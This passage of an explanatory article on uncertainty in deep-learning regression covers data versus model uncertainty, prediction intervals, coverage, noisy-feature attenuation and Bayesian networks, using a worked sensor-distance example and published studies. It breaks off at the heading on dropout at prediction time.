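# Data uncertainty, model uncertainty and calibrated prediction intervals in deep learning

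## What a regression network predicts and how its error is described

Uncertainty quantification in deep learning means reporting, along with a neural network's prediction, how far off that prediction may be. A neural network is a function with many adjustable parameters, which training sets so that the function's outputs come close to known examples. A "deep" network passes its input through many layers of these parameters. Predicting a quantity on a continuous scale, such as a price or a distance, is called regression.

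A network's prediction can differ from the measured value because the measurements are noisy, so even the right function would not match every case. This is called data uncertainty, or aleatoric uncertainty. Model uncertainty, or epistemic uncertainty, arises because training has not determined which function is right. People who act on a prediction usually want both combined in a prediction interval, a range (say 28 to 36 metres) that should contain the next measured value with a stated probability.

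### One number and no error bar

In regression, each example pairs one or more features, written x, with a target, written y, which the network should predict from x. Developers adjust the network's parameters on a training set of these pairs and use a separate test set to see how well it predicts new cases.

Take a network that estimates the distance to an obstacle from one sensor signal. In this invented case the true relation is

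distance = 30 + 2 × signal (in metres).

The signal is the only feature, and the measured distance is the target. The signal has mean 0 and standard deviation 1.5, and the measured distances scatter around the line with a standard deviation of 2 m. The variance of a quantity is its average squared difference from its mean, and the standard deviation is the square root of the variance, so the noise here has variance 4 m². At a signal of 1, the line gives 32 m, and most distances measured at that signal lie between 28 and 36 m.

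Training needs a score for how bad a prediction is, called a loss. The usual choice in regression is the squared error, the square of the difference between target and prediction, and training changes the parameters in small steps that lower its average over the training set. That choice determines what the network ends up returning. Fix the signal at 1 and suppose the network returns some number c. Then

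average of (y − c)² = variance of y + (mean of y − c)².

The variance of y does not depend on c, so the network does best when the last term is zero. This happens when c is the mean of the targets at that signal, so the ideal output is 32. *Machine Learning* (Duarte, Seljak and Terao, 2025), a review chapter for particle physicists, gives the general result, which holds whether or not the noise follows a bell curve.

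If the noise rises from 2 m to 10 m, the ideal network still returns 32. Its output does not show the spread, which is what Duarte and colleagues mean when they write that a trained regression model gives no notion of uncertainty for a fixed input. *A Survey of Uncertainty in Deep Neural Networks* (Gawlikowski, Njieutcheu Tassi and colleagues, 2021) likewise says that basic networks in general give either no estimate of certainty or a poor one.

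The average squared error on test cases shows how large errors tend to be, but it is a single figure for all inputs. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, compare this to a medical test, where the patient wants to know how reliable the result is in her own case rather than on average. Pearce, Zaki and colleagues (2018), in *High-Quality Prediction Intervals for Deep Learning*, give the example of a machine that is forecast to fail in 60 days. That forecast may not be enough to schedule a repair, but a range of 45 to 65 days, with 99% probability, is.

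### Splitting the error

The standard description of a regression problem is

y = f(x) + noise,

where f is the true function and the noise averages zero. In the distance example f is the line 30 + 2 × signal. Write f̂ for the function that the network has learned. Heskes, in *Practical confidence and prediction intervals*, splits the prediction error with one line of algebra:

y − f̂(x) = [f(x) − f̂(x)] + noise.

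Suppose the signal is 1, the network predicts 32.7 m and the measured distance is 29.8 m. The error is −2.9 m, of which −0.7 m is the gap between the true function and the learned one (32 − 32.7) and −2.2 m is noise (29.8 − 32). Someone running the network sees only the total, because splitting it requires knowing the true function f, and the network is used because f is unknown.

Pearce and colleagues point out that noise can arise because the process is random or because the features leave out some minor influence on the target. Gawlikowski and colleagues also count errors in measuring the features or targets as a source of noise. Estimating the size of the noise is a separate task.

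The gap has several causes. The training set is one of many possible samples, and a different sample would have led to a different function. Training is also random. Sluijterman, Cator and Heskes (2022), in *Confident Neural Network Regression with Bootstrapped Deep Ensembles*, stress that the starting values of the parameters and the order of the data vary from run to run, so two networks trained on identical data will disagree somewhat. Researchers can use ensembles, which are groups of separately trained networks, to measure model uncertainty from this disagreement. Finally, the network may be unable to represent f, or may consistently deviate from it in the same direction. The error that remains after averaging over training sets and training runs is called model bias.

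Gruber, Schenk and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning*, put these pieces together in the classical bias-variance decomposition. At a given input, and averaged over training sets,

expected squared error = noise variance + variance of f̂(x) + bias².

If the learned value in the distance example has variance 0.5 and no bias, the expected squared error is 4 + 0.5 + 0 = 4.5.

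Most work on neural networks drops the bias term from the error. The usual justification, which Pearce and colleagues report, is that a network with enough units can approximate nearly any function. Heskes also drops the term but acknowledges that the assumption of negligible bias is false. Networks trained on limited data tend to smooth over sharp peaks, and intervals built from variances alone come out too narrow because they ignore this.

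### The predictive distribution and its variance

A predictive distribution is more informative than a single number. It gives the probabilities that a model assigns to the possible values of the target y for a given input. One way to get it is to consider every function that is plausible given the training data. Each function, with its own noise, gives a distribution for y, and the predictive distribution is the average of these, weighted by how plausible each function is. Duarte and colleagues write this average as an integral over the network's parameters.

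The variance of such a distribution obeys the law of total variance:

Var(y) = E[Var(y | f)] + Var(E[y | f]),

where E stands for an average and the bar means "given". In words, the total variance is the average noise variance plus the variance of the predicted mean from one candidate function to the next. The former is data uncertainty and the latter is model uncertainty. In the distance example they are 4 and 0.5.

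The quantity after the bar in the law of total variance need not be a function. Gruber and colleagues use a missing feature instead. If the sensor in the distance example is unplugged, the best available guess is always 30 m. The variance of the distance is then the old noise variance, 4, plus the variance of the line's value as the signal varies, which is 2² × 1.5² = 9. The total is 13, for a standard deviation of 3.6 m. Someone without the sensor has to treat all 13 as noise, while someone with it has a noise variance of only 4. The amount of data uncertainty therefore depends on which features the network is given, which is one reason for the disputes over how to define it.

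### Intervals

A prediction interval is a range built to contain a new observed target with a stated probability, called the nominal level when written as a percentage. If the noise follows a bell curve, 95% of it falls within 1.96 standard deviations of zero. If f were known exactly, a 95% prediction interval for the distance would be f(x) ± 1.96 × 2 m, or about f(x) ± 3.9 m.

A confidence interval concerns the true function value f(x) and excludes the noise in new measurements. Sluijterman and colleagues define it by imagining the experiment repeated endlessly, each time with a new training set, a newly trained network and a new interval. A 95% confidence interval contains f(x) in 95% of those repetitions. If the learned value has a variance of 0.5, the interval is f̂(x) ± 1.96 × √0.5, or about ±1.4 m. The prediction interval also accounts for measurement noise, which raises the total variance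 to 4.5, so it is f̂(x) ± 1.96 × √4.5, or about ±4.2 m.

Model uncertainty alone sets the width of the confidence interval. The prediction interval also includes data uncertainty, so it is always wider. The variances from the two sources add, and the interval's width depends on the square root of their sum, so the larger source dominates. Here model uncertainty widens the prediction interval only from ±3.9 m to ±4.2 m.

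When a straight line is fitted to eight training examples, the learned value at a signal of 0 has a variance of 0.5. With n training examples, the variance is roughly (4/n) × (1 + signal²/2.25), where 2.25 is the variance of the signal. It therefore falls with more data and rises as the signal moves away from 0. All the intervals below are 95% intervals, calculated assuming the noise variance is known.

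| Training examples | Signal | Variance of learned value | Confidence interval | Prediction interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 0.5 | ±1.4 m | ±4.2 m |
| 8 | 3 | 2.5 | ±3.1 m | ±5.0 m |
| 800 | 0 | 0.005 | ±0.14 m | ±3.9 m |
| 800 | 3 | 0.025 | ±0.31 m | ±3.9 m |

With a hundred times more data, the confidence interval becomes ten times narrower, but the prediction interval stays at ±3.9 m because more data does not reduce the noise. With only eight training examples, the learned value becomes much less certain at a signal of 3, which is two standard deviations from the mean and has few examples near it. Pearce and colleagues expect the same pattern in neural networks, although these are not straight lines and no formula this simple describes them. Model uncertainty should grow where training data are sparse, and noise should dominate where they are plentiful.

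Which interval matters to a driver depends on the source of the 2 m of scatter. If the scatter comes entirely from the instrument that recorded the training distances, the obstacle is at f(x), and the confidence interval matters. If obstacles with the same signal actually stand at different distances, the prediction interval matters.

### Coverage

Coverage is the share of cases in which the prediction interval contains the true value. If 950 of 1,000 test distances fall inside their intervals, the estimated coverage is 95%. The nominal level is the coverage that the maker of the intervals states. Intervals are calibrated when their coverage equals their nominal level.

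An interval that leaves out model uncertainty can easily contain fewer new measurements than intended. The ±3.9 m interval is right only when f is known. If it is centered on the value learned from eight examples instead, then over many repetitions it contains about 93.5% of new measurements at a signal of 0 and about 88% at a signal of 3.

Heskes found a larger shortfall on an artificial problem with 50 noisy training points. Nominal 68% prediction intervals contained only 58% of 1,000 test points when their width was based on training errors, with no allowance for model uncertainty. A method that allowed for model uncertainty and measured errors on held-out points reached 65%. Heskes attributes most of the improvement to the held-out points, because a network fits its training data too closely for the errors there to be a reliable estimate of its errors on new data.

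The stated 95% probability is also an average over training runs, so the coverage of the one network someone deploys may differ from it. Once a network is trained, its gap from f at a given input is fixed. The ±4.2 m interval contains about 96% of new measurements at that input if the gap is zero, and about 91% if it is 1.4 m.

Bayesian methods produce a credible interval, which is written like a confidence interval but has a different meaning. A 95% credible interval contains the unknown quantity with 95% probability, given the observed data and a prior, which is a distribution of belief fixed before seeing the data. This definition doesn't involve repeating the experiment, so the interval need not have 95% coverage, though Sluijterman and colleagues note that researchers commonly check its coverage anyway. Duarte and colleagues observe that nobody has much insight into what the parameters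 of a deep network should be, which makes a prior over them hard to justify, even if the resulting model performs well.

### Where the two words come from

"Aleatory" comes from the Latin *alea*, a dice game, and "epistemic" from the Greek *episteme*, knowledge (*It's all in your head*, 2026). Philosophers used both terms for probability before anyone used them for models. "Probability" can mean a degree of belief or a long-run frequency. The philosopher Ian Hacking traced this double meaning back to around 1660, and Daston (2007) reviews that history in *The History of Emergences*.

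Engineers adopted the terms "aleatory" and "epistemic" for risk analysis. According to *Classification of Aleatory Variability and Epistemic Uncertainty for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analyses*, earthquake specialists have used both concepts widely since the 1980s. A US committee on earthquake hazard defined aleatory uncertainty as inherent in a random phenomenon and epistemic uncertainty as the result of incomplete knowledge. The National Academies' *Treatment of Uncertainty* reviewed that committee's guidance and found the distinction between the two types ambiguous.

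Hüllermeier and Waegeman cite Senge and colleagues, who drew the distinction in machine learning in 2014 with medical decisions in mind, and Kendall and Gal, who advocated it for deep learning in 2017. Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate it with a coin toss, whose outcome nobody can predict even with more information about the coin, and a Swahili word. Someone who knows no Swahili may be just as unsure whether *kichwa* means head or tail, but can look it up.

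Epistemic uncertainty has a narrower meaning in deep learning than in the older risk literature. Gruber and colleagues note that in the older literature almost any new knowledge could reduce it, including expert opinion and additional variables. Deep learning researchers tend to assume that their networks are flexible enough to represent the right function, so they have come to use the term for uncertainty about the parameters, which more training data would reduce. The terminology can seem reversed to physicists, who are used to statistical uncertainty shrinking as an experiment runs longer while systematic uncertainty stays the same. Duarte and colleagues warn them that machine learning texts often equate "statistical" with aleatoric uncertainty, the part that more data cannot reduce.

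## Data uncertainty from noisy targets and noisy features

Data uncertainty includes noise in the targets and noise in the features. Target noise scatters the training examples around the true function without shifting that function, so with enough examples a network can learn both the function and the size of the scatter. Feature noise changes which function the network learns, and adding more examples does not correct this.

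### Noise that varies from input to input

The simplest assumption about target noise is that its variance is the same for every input. Developers can then train with the squared error and estimate the variance by averaging the squared errors on held-out cases. In the distance example, this gives about 4 m², plus a little for the gap between the learned function and the true one.

The noise often depends on the input. Kendall and Gal (2017), in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, give the example of estimating depth from a photograph. A textured scene with strong vanishing lines should allow a confident prediction, and a blank wall should not.

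A single variance describes such cases poorly. Suppose that half of the obstacles are near, with a noise standard deviation of 1 m, and half are far, with a standard deviation of 3 m. The average variance is (1 + 9)/2 = 5 m², which gives a 95% interval of ±4.4 m. That interval contains nearly all measurements of near obstacles but only about 86% of measurements of far ones. The correct 95% intervals are ±2.0 m for near obstacles and ±5.9 m for far ones.

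### The mean-and-variance loss

To produce intervals of different widths, a network can have two outputs, a mean μ and a variance σ². The loss for training it comes from the formula for the bell curve, which gives a measured target y the probability density

exp(−(y − μ)² / 2σ²) / √(2πσ²).

Training should make this density high for the targets in the training set. Taking the logarithm, reversing the sign so that lower is better, and dropping a constant leaves

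loss = (y − μ)² / (2σ²) + ½ log σ².

Most papers call this the Gaussian negative log-likelihood.

The training set doesn't label the noise at each input, and the loss doesn't need these labels. If V is the average squared error where the signal is 1, the average loss there is V/(2σ²) + ½ log σ², which is lowest when σ² = V. For V = 4, an output of σ² = 4 gives a loss of 1.19. An overconfident output of 1 gives 2.00 because the squared error is divided by too small a number, and an overcautious output of 16 gives 1.51 because the logarithm is larger. Few training examples share exactly the same signal, so in practice the network pools the errors of similar inputs.

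The ideal outputs are the true mean and variance even if the noise is not Gaussian. Only the conversion from variance to a ±1.96σ interval assumes Gaussian noise. Any systematic error in the predicted mean also inflates the learned variance.

Nix and Weigend proposed the loss for small networks in 1994, and Kendall and Gal brought it into computer vision, predicting a mean and a variance for every pixel of a depth map. Their network outputs the logarithm of the variance, s = log σ², so the loss becomes ½ exp(−s)(y − μ)² + ½ s. Any value of s gives a positive variance, and the loss avoids division by zero. Kendall and Gal regarded data uncertainty as the more useful kind to model when training sets are large, because plentiful data removes most model uncertainty.

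Kendall and Gal also noted that the loss gives less weight to noisy cases. During training, each case contributes a gradient of (μ − y)/σ² with respect to the predicted mean. A 2 m error on a far obstacle, with σ² = 9, therefore has one ninth the effect of the same error on a near one, with σ² = 1. This is sensible when the far measurements really are noisier, since they then provide less information about the true function. The term ½ log σ² stops the network from discounting every case. Kendall and Gal attribute part of a 1–3% improvement over standard networks to this weighting.

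### How training fails

A large error can also mean that the network has not yet learned a difficult part of the function, and the loss gives less weight to those errors too. In *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks*, Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues (2022) trained a network on y = 0.4 sin(2πx) with very little added noise (standard deviation 0.01). After ten million updates, the network still fitted only part of the curve and predicted a large variance for the rest. When trained with squared error instead, it fitted the whole curve after about 100,000 updates.

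Early in training, the network happens to fit some stretches of the curve better than others. The predicted variance σ² falls there, which gives those points more weight in updates to the predicted mean μ, while the badly fitted stretches keep a high variance and a low weight. Once σ² matches the squared error, the gradient with respect to μ, (μ − y)/σ², is about 1/(μ − y), so the largest errors get the smallest corrections. Seitzer and colleagues compare this to a change in sampling, as if the chance of drawing a given point from the badly fitted stretch had dropped from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000.

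Their remedy multiplies each case's loss by σ^(2β), a factor that training treats as a constant. At β = 0 the loss is unchanged, and at β = 1 training adjusts the mean exactly as it would with the squared error. They recommend β = 0.5. In a simulated task where the network predicts how an object will slide, this cut the error by two-thirds. The original loss had discounted the cases that mattered most, those containing the physical interactions. On depth maps of indoor scenes, the setting closest to the distance example, the error fell only slightly, from 0.385 to 0.379, and the log-likelihood, which is the loss with its sign reversed, got worse.

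A different failure affects networks large enough to fit every training target exactly, including the noise. Their training errors go to zero, so the loss can fall without limit as the predicted variance also goes to zero. Jordahn, Harrison and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression*, avoid this by training the mean with squared error, freezing it, and fitting the variance on held-out data. Nix and Weigend had recommended held-out data for the same reason.

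Freezing the mean can make the variance harder to predict. Fog, for example, might double the scatter in distance at a given signal without changing the average. Predicting the mean doesn't require information about fog, so the last layer of a network trained only for that task may contain nothing from which to predict the variance. Jordahn and colleagues therefore also fit linear variance predictors to the intermediate layers, where such information is more likely to survive, and average the resulting distributions.

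On most of the molecular, image and tabular datasets tested, this method matched or beat networks that learned both outputs together. In one molecular task, 200 held-out examples were enough. Seitzer and colleagues' loss did better on California house prices, however.

Jordahn and colleagues also question whether the neglect of hard cases is common. In their experiments, the older losses gave accurate means as long as training continued until the mean settled. The variances were far too small but mostly in the right order, and multiplying them all by one factor, set on held-out data, corrected them. Jordahn and colleagues suspect that other researchers stopped training too early, when the held-out log-likelihood was best. Early stopping cannot explain the poor fit to the sine curve, which remained after ten million updates. Network size may explain more of the difference in results, since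 Seitzer and colleagues found that larger networks tended to fit the sine better, and Jordahn and colleagues studied only large ones.

Another approach is to have the network output the "natural" form, which consists of the mean divided by the variance and the negative inverse of the variance. *Uncertainty Quantification for Regression using Proper Scoring Rules* (2025) uses this form to make training more stable, but *Amplitude Uncertainties Everywhere All at Once* (2025) reports that this form can reduce accuracy when the data contain no noise.

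### What a noisy sensor does to the fit

So far the network has read the signal exactly. Now call the true signal ζ (zeta) and let the network read

x = ζ + sensor noise,

where the sensor noise has a standard deviation of 0.75. The true signal still has a standard deviation of 1.5, and the measured distance is still 30 + 2ζ plus target noise with variance 4.

Under squared-error loss, the slope of the best straight line is the covariance of reading and distance divided by the variance of the readings. The sensor noise is unrelated to the distance, so the covariance stays at 2 × 2.25 = 4.5. The noise raises the variance of the readings from 2.25 to 2.25 + 0.5625 = 2.8125. The fitted slope is therefore 4.5/2.8125 = 1.6 instead of the true 2.

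The scatter around the line also grows. The measured distances have a total variance of 13, as with the unplugged sensor. The fitted line accounts for 1.6² × 2.8125 = 7.2 of this, which leaves 5.8. A mean-and-variance network trained on these readings would ideally learn the slope 1.6 and the variance 5.8, and its outputs would not show that the true slope is 2 and the true variance is 4.

The slope shrinks because extreme readings tend to be extreme partly by chance. A reading of 3 comes, on average, from a true signal of 2.4. In general the slope is multiplied by

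1 / (1 + (sensor noise / spread of the true signal)²),

where both quantities are standard deviations. Here the ratio is 0.5 and the factor is 0.8. Statisticians call the effect attenuation or regression dilution.

*Why Machine Learning Models Systematically Underestimate Extreme Values* (2024) described how this distorts astronomers' models. In *Why Machine Learning Models Systematically Underestimate Extreme Values II*, Ting (2025) tested whether it also affects a neural network. The true relation was y = 2x, and the network had over 4,000 parameters and 1,000 training examples. When the feature noise was as large as the spread of the signal, the predictions covered only half of the true range, the same fraction as for a fitted line. Penalising large parameters, a common way to prevent overfitting, made no difference. Ting notes that people often attribute underpredicted extreme values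 to noisy targets or a shortage of extreme examples, though the effect occurs without either.

More data does not remove the bias caused by a noisy feature. In *Controlling for Omitted Variable Bias in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), a network learns the effect of an image on a target while a second variable accounts for other influences. If that variable is exact, the bias in the estimated effect shrinks as the sample grows, but if it is noisy, the bias levels off at a value that rises with the noise.

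Shrinkage is weaker when several sensors respond to the same underlying quantity. Ting found less of it with 10 or 30 such features than with 3, because independent errors are rarely all in the same direction.

Nevin, Ćiprijanović and Nord (2024), in *DeepUQ*, tested whether the learned variance reflects feature noise correctly. They added noise to either the features or the targets, in a straight-line problem and in simulated galaxy images whose target was the sum of the pixel values. They compared ensembles of mean-and-variance networks with evidential regression, in which a single network outputs a distribution over possible means and variances. The predicted noise always rose with the true noise, but by their test it was the right size in only 7 of 12 ensemble experiments and 2 of 12 evidential ones. The largest discrepancies came from images with heavy pixel noise.

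The benchmark may explain part of that last discrepancy. Nevin and colleagues calculated the correct uncertainty as if the network simply added up the noisy pixels. A network that had learned what the galaxies look like could ignore noise in the empty parts of the image, and its correct uncertainty would then be lower than the benchmark.

### The best prediction and the true relation

The line with slope 1.6 is the best way to predict the distance from the noisy reading, even though shrinkage is usually described as a bias. That line's average squared error is 5.8, while putting the noisy reading into the true line, with slope 2, gives 4 + 2² × 0.5625 = 6.25. The shrunken slope is the better choice for someone who will always use the same sensor on the same mix of obstacles and who cares about the average error.

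The fitted line is no longer the best predictor when the sensor's noise changes. If the sensor ages and its noise doubles to 1.5, the best slope becomes 1.0, with a variance of 8.5. The old line has an average squared error of 10.1, and its 95% intervals of ±4.7 m contain only about 86% of new measurements. If a better sensor removes the noise, the old line still predicts 34.8 m for a true signal of 3, but the average measured distance there is 36 m.

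The shrunken slope also misdescribes how signal and distance are related, which is usually what a scientist wants to know, and it causes systematic errors for particular obstacles. At a true signal of −3, the obstacle is 24 m away, but the predictions average 25.2 m. The nearest obstacles, which matter most to a driver, therefore appear farther away than they are.

The true slope removes this error but adds scatter, since it multiplies the sensor noise by 2 instead of 1.6. In this example, the true slope gives the smaller squared error for obstacles whose true signal lies more than 1.5 standard deviations from the mean, and the shrunken slope does better for all the others. The choice between them depends on how serious errors at the extremes are.

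Ting recovers the true relation by making the true signal of every training example an additional unknown. Training adjusts the network f and all the values ζ together to minimise the sum over examples of

(y − f(ζ))² / (target noise variance) + (x − ζ)² / (feature noise variance).

The second term keeps each ζ close to its reading, and the first lets it move when the measured target is evidence that the reading was wrong. With one feature, the method removed the shrinkage on average, even when noise and signal were equally large, though results varied more from run to run at that noise level. With three features and the same noise level, the predictions covered 70% of the true range, against 20% for an ordinary network. The method requires both noise variances as inputs, and Ting recommends it mainly when the feature noise is less than about half the spread of the data.

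### Errors-in-variables with uncertainty estimates

Ting's correction yields a function but no interval. Martin and Elster (2021), in *Errors-in-Variables for deep learning*, use the same model and add estimates of uncertainty:

x = ζ + feature noise, y = f(ζ) + target noise.

For each training example, the method draws several candidate values of ζ around the reading x and averages the probability density of the measured target over them. It represents model uncertainty with dropout, which randomly switches off units of the network so that repeated predictions differ.

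For a new reading, the method draws many candidate signals and many versions of the network. The law of total variance splits the spread of the resulting predictions f(ζ) into two parts:

- model uncertainty, which is the variance across versions of the network, averaged over the candidate signals
- data uncertainty, which is the variance across candidate signals, after averaging over the versions of the network.

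Neither part contains the target noise, which Martin and Elster add only when the aim is to predict a new noisy target.

In the distance example, the data uncertainty is the squared slope times the variance of the true signal given the reading. That variance is 1/(1/2.25 + 1/0.5625) = 0.45, so the data uncertainty is 4 × 0.45 = 1.8, which equals the increase in noise variance from 4 to 5.8. In their experiments, Martin and Elster treat all true signals as equally likely before the reading. That assumption would give a larger value here, 4 × 0.5625 = 2.25, because it ignores the rarity of extreme signals.

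The method cannot learn both noise levels freely. When Martin and Elster tried, the estimated feature noise often fell to zero. They therefore fix the ratio of feature noise to target noise in advance and learn only one of the two. They call the ratio the Deming factor, after the statistician W. Edwards Deming.

The distance example shows a deeper reason to fix it. Suppose one case has a noisy sensor, a slope of 2 and a target noise variance of 4, while another has a perfect sensor, a slope of 1.6, a target noise variance of 5.8 and a wider spread of true signals. In both cases the readings have variance 2.8125, the distances have variance 13 and their covariance is 4.5. If the signals and noise are normally distributed, both cases produce the same distribution of data, so we can't tell them apart however many such data we collect. We need other information, such as repeated readings of one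 stationary obstacle.

Martin and Elster tested the method on two artificial problems with known true functions. One was a curve shaped like a Mexican hat, with 300 training examples, and the other was a wavy function of five features, with 100,000. The table shows how often nominal 95% intervals contained the true function value when the network received noisy inputs, averaged over 20 training runs.

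| Feature noise | Hat, errors-in-variables | Hat, ordinary | Five features, errors-in-variables | Five features, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 97% | 90% | 96% | 80% |
| 0.07 | 93% | 82% | 92% | 63% |
| 0.10 | 91% | 72% | 79% | 42% |

The comparison somewhat favors the new method, because the ordinary network's intervals include only model uncertainty. But adding its learned target noise would have widened them by a similar amount everywhere, whereas feature noise matters mainly where the curve is steep. Martin and Elster also chose the Deming factors knowing the true noise levels, and coverage still dropped to 79% in the hardest case. Measured against noisy targets, the new method's errors were about the same for the hat and slightly larger for the five-feature problem, so a developer who compared only accuracy would have seen no reason to use it. Nobody can compute this kind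 of coverage for Martin and Elster's real datasets, on wine quality and Boston house prices, because the true values are unknown.

### Which quantity the interval should contain

Martin and Elster argue that the interval should exclude target noise when the aim is to predict the true value. In the distance example, this applies when all 2 m of scatter comes from the instrument that recorded the training distances. For that case, the table gives 95% intervals for both aims, assuming enough training data to remove model uncertainty.

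| Sensor noise | Fitted slope | Variance around the fit | Next measured distance | True distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 2.0 | 4.0 | ±3.9 m | exact |
| 0.75 | 1.6 | 5.8 | ±4.7 m | ±2.6 m |
| 1.5 | 1.0 | 8.5 | ±5.7 m | ±4.2 m |
| no sensor | 0 | 13.0 | ±7.1 m | ±5.9 m |

Sensor noise leaves an uncertainty of ±2.6 m in the true distance however much training data the developers collect, whereas with a perfect sensor, more data would eventually determine that distance. A confidence interval for the fitted line would omit the uncertainty from sensor noise, and an interval for the next measured distance would be almost twice as wide as the driver needs.

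The narrower interval is hard to check. An interval of ±2.6 m contains the true distance 95% of the time but only about 72% of the measured distances, so it would look badly calibrated when tested against ordinary noisy data. Held-out cases used to set interval widths have the same problem, because their distances are also measured with noise. Developers also can't compute the interval without knowing how much of the variance of 5.8 comes from the recording instrument, which they can learn only by studying that instrument.

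In practice, the 2 m may combine instrument error with real differences in where obstacles stand. The interval should then exclude only the instrument error, but a model trained with the mean-and-variance loss estimates just the total.

### Giving the network the noise level

Many sensors come with a stated accuracy, which can be used after training a network as usual to calculate how sensor noise affects the output. Diamzon and Venturi (2025), in *Uncertainty propagation in feed-forward neural network models*, replace the network with its linear approximation around the reading. For a single feature, the output variance is then the squared slope times the noise variance. Their formulas agreed closely with simulations, even for large disturbances.

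This measures how much the prediction would vary if the sensor took the reading again, which differs from the prediction's error. The line with slope 1.6 gives 1.6² × 0.5625 = 1.44, whereas the average squared error against the true distance is 1.8. The other 0.36 comes from the shrunken slope. If the network also outputs a variance, it has already learned 5.8, which includes the sensor noise, so adding the 1.44 would count that noise twice.

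Alternatively, the network can receive the noise level as a feature. In the distance example, it could then learn a slope of 1.6 for readings with noise of 0.75 and 1.0 for readings with noise of 1.5, with the matching variances. Valdenegro-Toro and Zullich (2025) tested networks with two inputs, one for the measured values and one for their noise, in *Can Bayesian Neural Networks Explicitly Model Input Uncertainty?* They trained the networks at one noise level and raised the stated noise at test time, expecting the output uncertainty to rise.

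In two classification tasks, it rose clearly for ensembles and for Flipout, a method that gives each parameter a probability distribution. Dropout and the other methods barely responded. Ensembles also responded most in a small regression task. When the training data for one of the classification tasks included several noise levels, most methods learned to ignore the stated noise.

This result is hard to interpret because Valdenegro-Toro and Zullich gave the networks uncorrupted data points and varied only the noise input. The stated noise therefore did not affect the right answer, so the networks should have learned to ignore it. The ensembles may have responded only because the noise values were unlike any in their training data. A fairer test would corrupt the features by the stated amount.

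*DnNP* (2026), from a team at Northeastern University, does use corrupted features. It extends neural processes, which are networks trained on many small, related datasets to make predictions on a new one from a few examples. An added network estimates the clean features from the noisy ones and the stated noise level, and the model averages its predictions over these estimates. The paper proves that a model that treats noisy features as exact and keeps its output variance fixed can never match the ideal predictive distribution. The proof depends on the fixed variance. In the distance example, an ordinary network that also outputs a variance can match the ideal by learning 1.6 and 5.8.

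The team tested the method on fine-particle pollution measured by 34 sensors in Brookline, Massachusetts, taking the noise in temperature and humidity from the manufacturer's specifications. The prediction error was up to 30% lower than with a standard neural process, and it also fell in all three versions of a test on air pressure in California. Feature noise is unlikely to account for all of the improvement. The stated temperature accuracy is 0.2 °C, and if temperatures vary by 5 °C, noise of that size shrinks an estimated slope by less than 0.2%.

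A test with handwritten digits raises the same doubt. The standard model's accuracy fell from 71% to 21% when the pixel positions were shifted by about a fiftieth of a pixel, far more than such a small shift should cause. Something else probably lowered the standard model's accuracy, and the added network may help for reasons unrelated to noise.

More reassuringly, the same paper has evidence that a model can tolerate some error in the stated noise. The model was trained on artificial curves with a true feature noise of 0.3, using assumed values from 0.15 to 0.6. Its error stayed between 0.36 and 0.41, compared with 0.37 at the correct value. The model could also learn the noise level from the data, though it slightly overestimated it. It had thousands of related curves to learn from, whereas the distance example has a single line, and its sensor noise cannot be learned from the data.

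## Model uncertainty and the methods that estimate it

Model uncertainty concerns the gap between the learned function f̂ and the true function f. Since f is unknown, most methods produce many functions that fit the training data and measure how much their predictions differ. That spread does not include error that all the functions share, and researchers disagree about how much this matters.

### Where model uncertainty comes from

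Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, distinguish five sources. In the distance example they would look like this:

- Finite training sample: a line fitted to eight measured distances has a variance of 0.5 at a signal of 0, because another eight would have given a different line.
- Training randomness: a straight line has a single best fit, but a network can reach different functions from the same data.
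- A model class that is too narrow: if the distance really follows a curve, no straight line is right, however many examples the developers collect.
- Bias from regularisation: regularisation is anything in training that discourages complicated functions, such as a penalty on large parameters. If it shrinks the slope from 2 to 1.8, the prediction at a signal of 3 is 35.4 m instead of 36 m.
- Inputs unlike the training data: nearly all the training signals lie between −4.5 and 4.5, so they say little about the distance at a signal of 9.

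The names for these sources vary from paper to paper. Jiménez and colleagues call the effect of a finite sample "data uncertainty" and use "model uncertainty" only for the errors caused by a narrow model class and by regularisation. In *Quantifying Epistemic Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, Huang, Lam and Zhang (2021) restrict "model uncertainty" further, to the errors caused by a narrow model class. Here, data uncertainty still means noise, and model uncertainty covers all five sources.

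The sources call for different remedies. More data reduces the effect of the finite sample, while averaging several networks reduces training randomness. Huang and colleagues show that when m networks learn from the same data, the variance of their average prediction is

finite-sample variance + (training variance)/m.

Averaging m networks does not divide the finite-sample variance by m, because all of them were trained on the same examples. A more flexible network or weaker regularisation can reduce bias, but it usually makes the learned function vary more from one training sample to another.

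### Bayesian neural networks

The Bayesian approach gives every possible setting of the network's parameters w a probability. Bayes' rule combines the prior with the training data to give a posterior:

posterior(w) ∝ probability of the training targets given w × prior(w).

Settings that fit the data well gain probability from the others. To make a prediction, one draws many settings from the posterior and runs the network with each. The variance of the predicted means is the model uncertainty.

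Suppose we know the slope in the distance example but not the height of the line at a signal of 0. Eight measurements at that signal average 30 m, and the noise variance is 4. With a very broad prior, the posterior is centered on 30 m with variance 4/8 = 0.5, as in the classical calculation. If the developers instead start with a prior centered on 28 m with variance 0.5, the prior and the data count equally, so the posterior is centered on 29 m with variance 0.25. If the true height is 30 m, this prior has halved the posterior variance while moving the center 1 m away from the true value.

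For a network with millions of parameters, nobody can calculate the posterior exactly. In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) approximated it closely with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which draws samples by simulating a particle moving over a surface defined by the posterior. They spread the work over 512 specialised chips, and a single sample can take tens of thousands of passes through the training data. The resulting networks predicted better than single networks and ensembles, but did surprisingly badly when the test data differed from the training data. Izmailov and colleagues present the method as a research tool and do not recommend it for applications.

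Methods that need less computation fit a simple distribution, often a bell curve, around one good setting of the parameters. *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles* (2025) calls this a crude approximation, because many separate settings fit the training data well.

A Bayesian posterior reflects the uncertainty from having a finite sample, and it narrows as data accumulate. Jain and Bates (2025) point out in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* that the posterior does not reflect training randomness, because its definition involves no training procedure. It also cannot show that the model class is too narrow, because a posterior over straight lines, for example, contains only straight lines.

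### Dropout at prediction time

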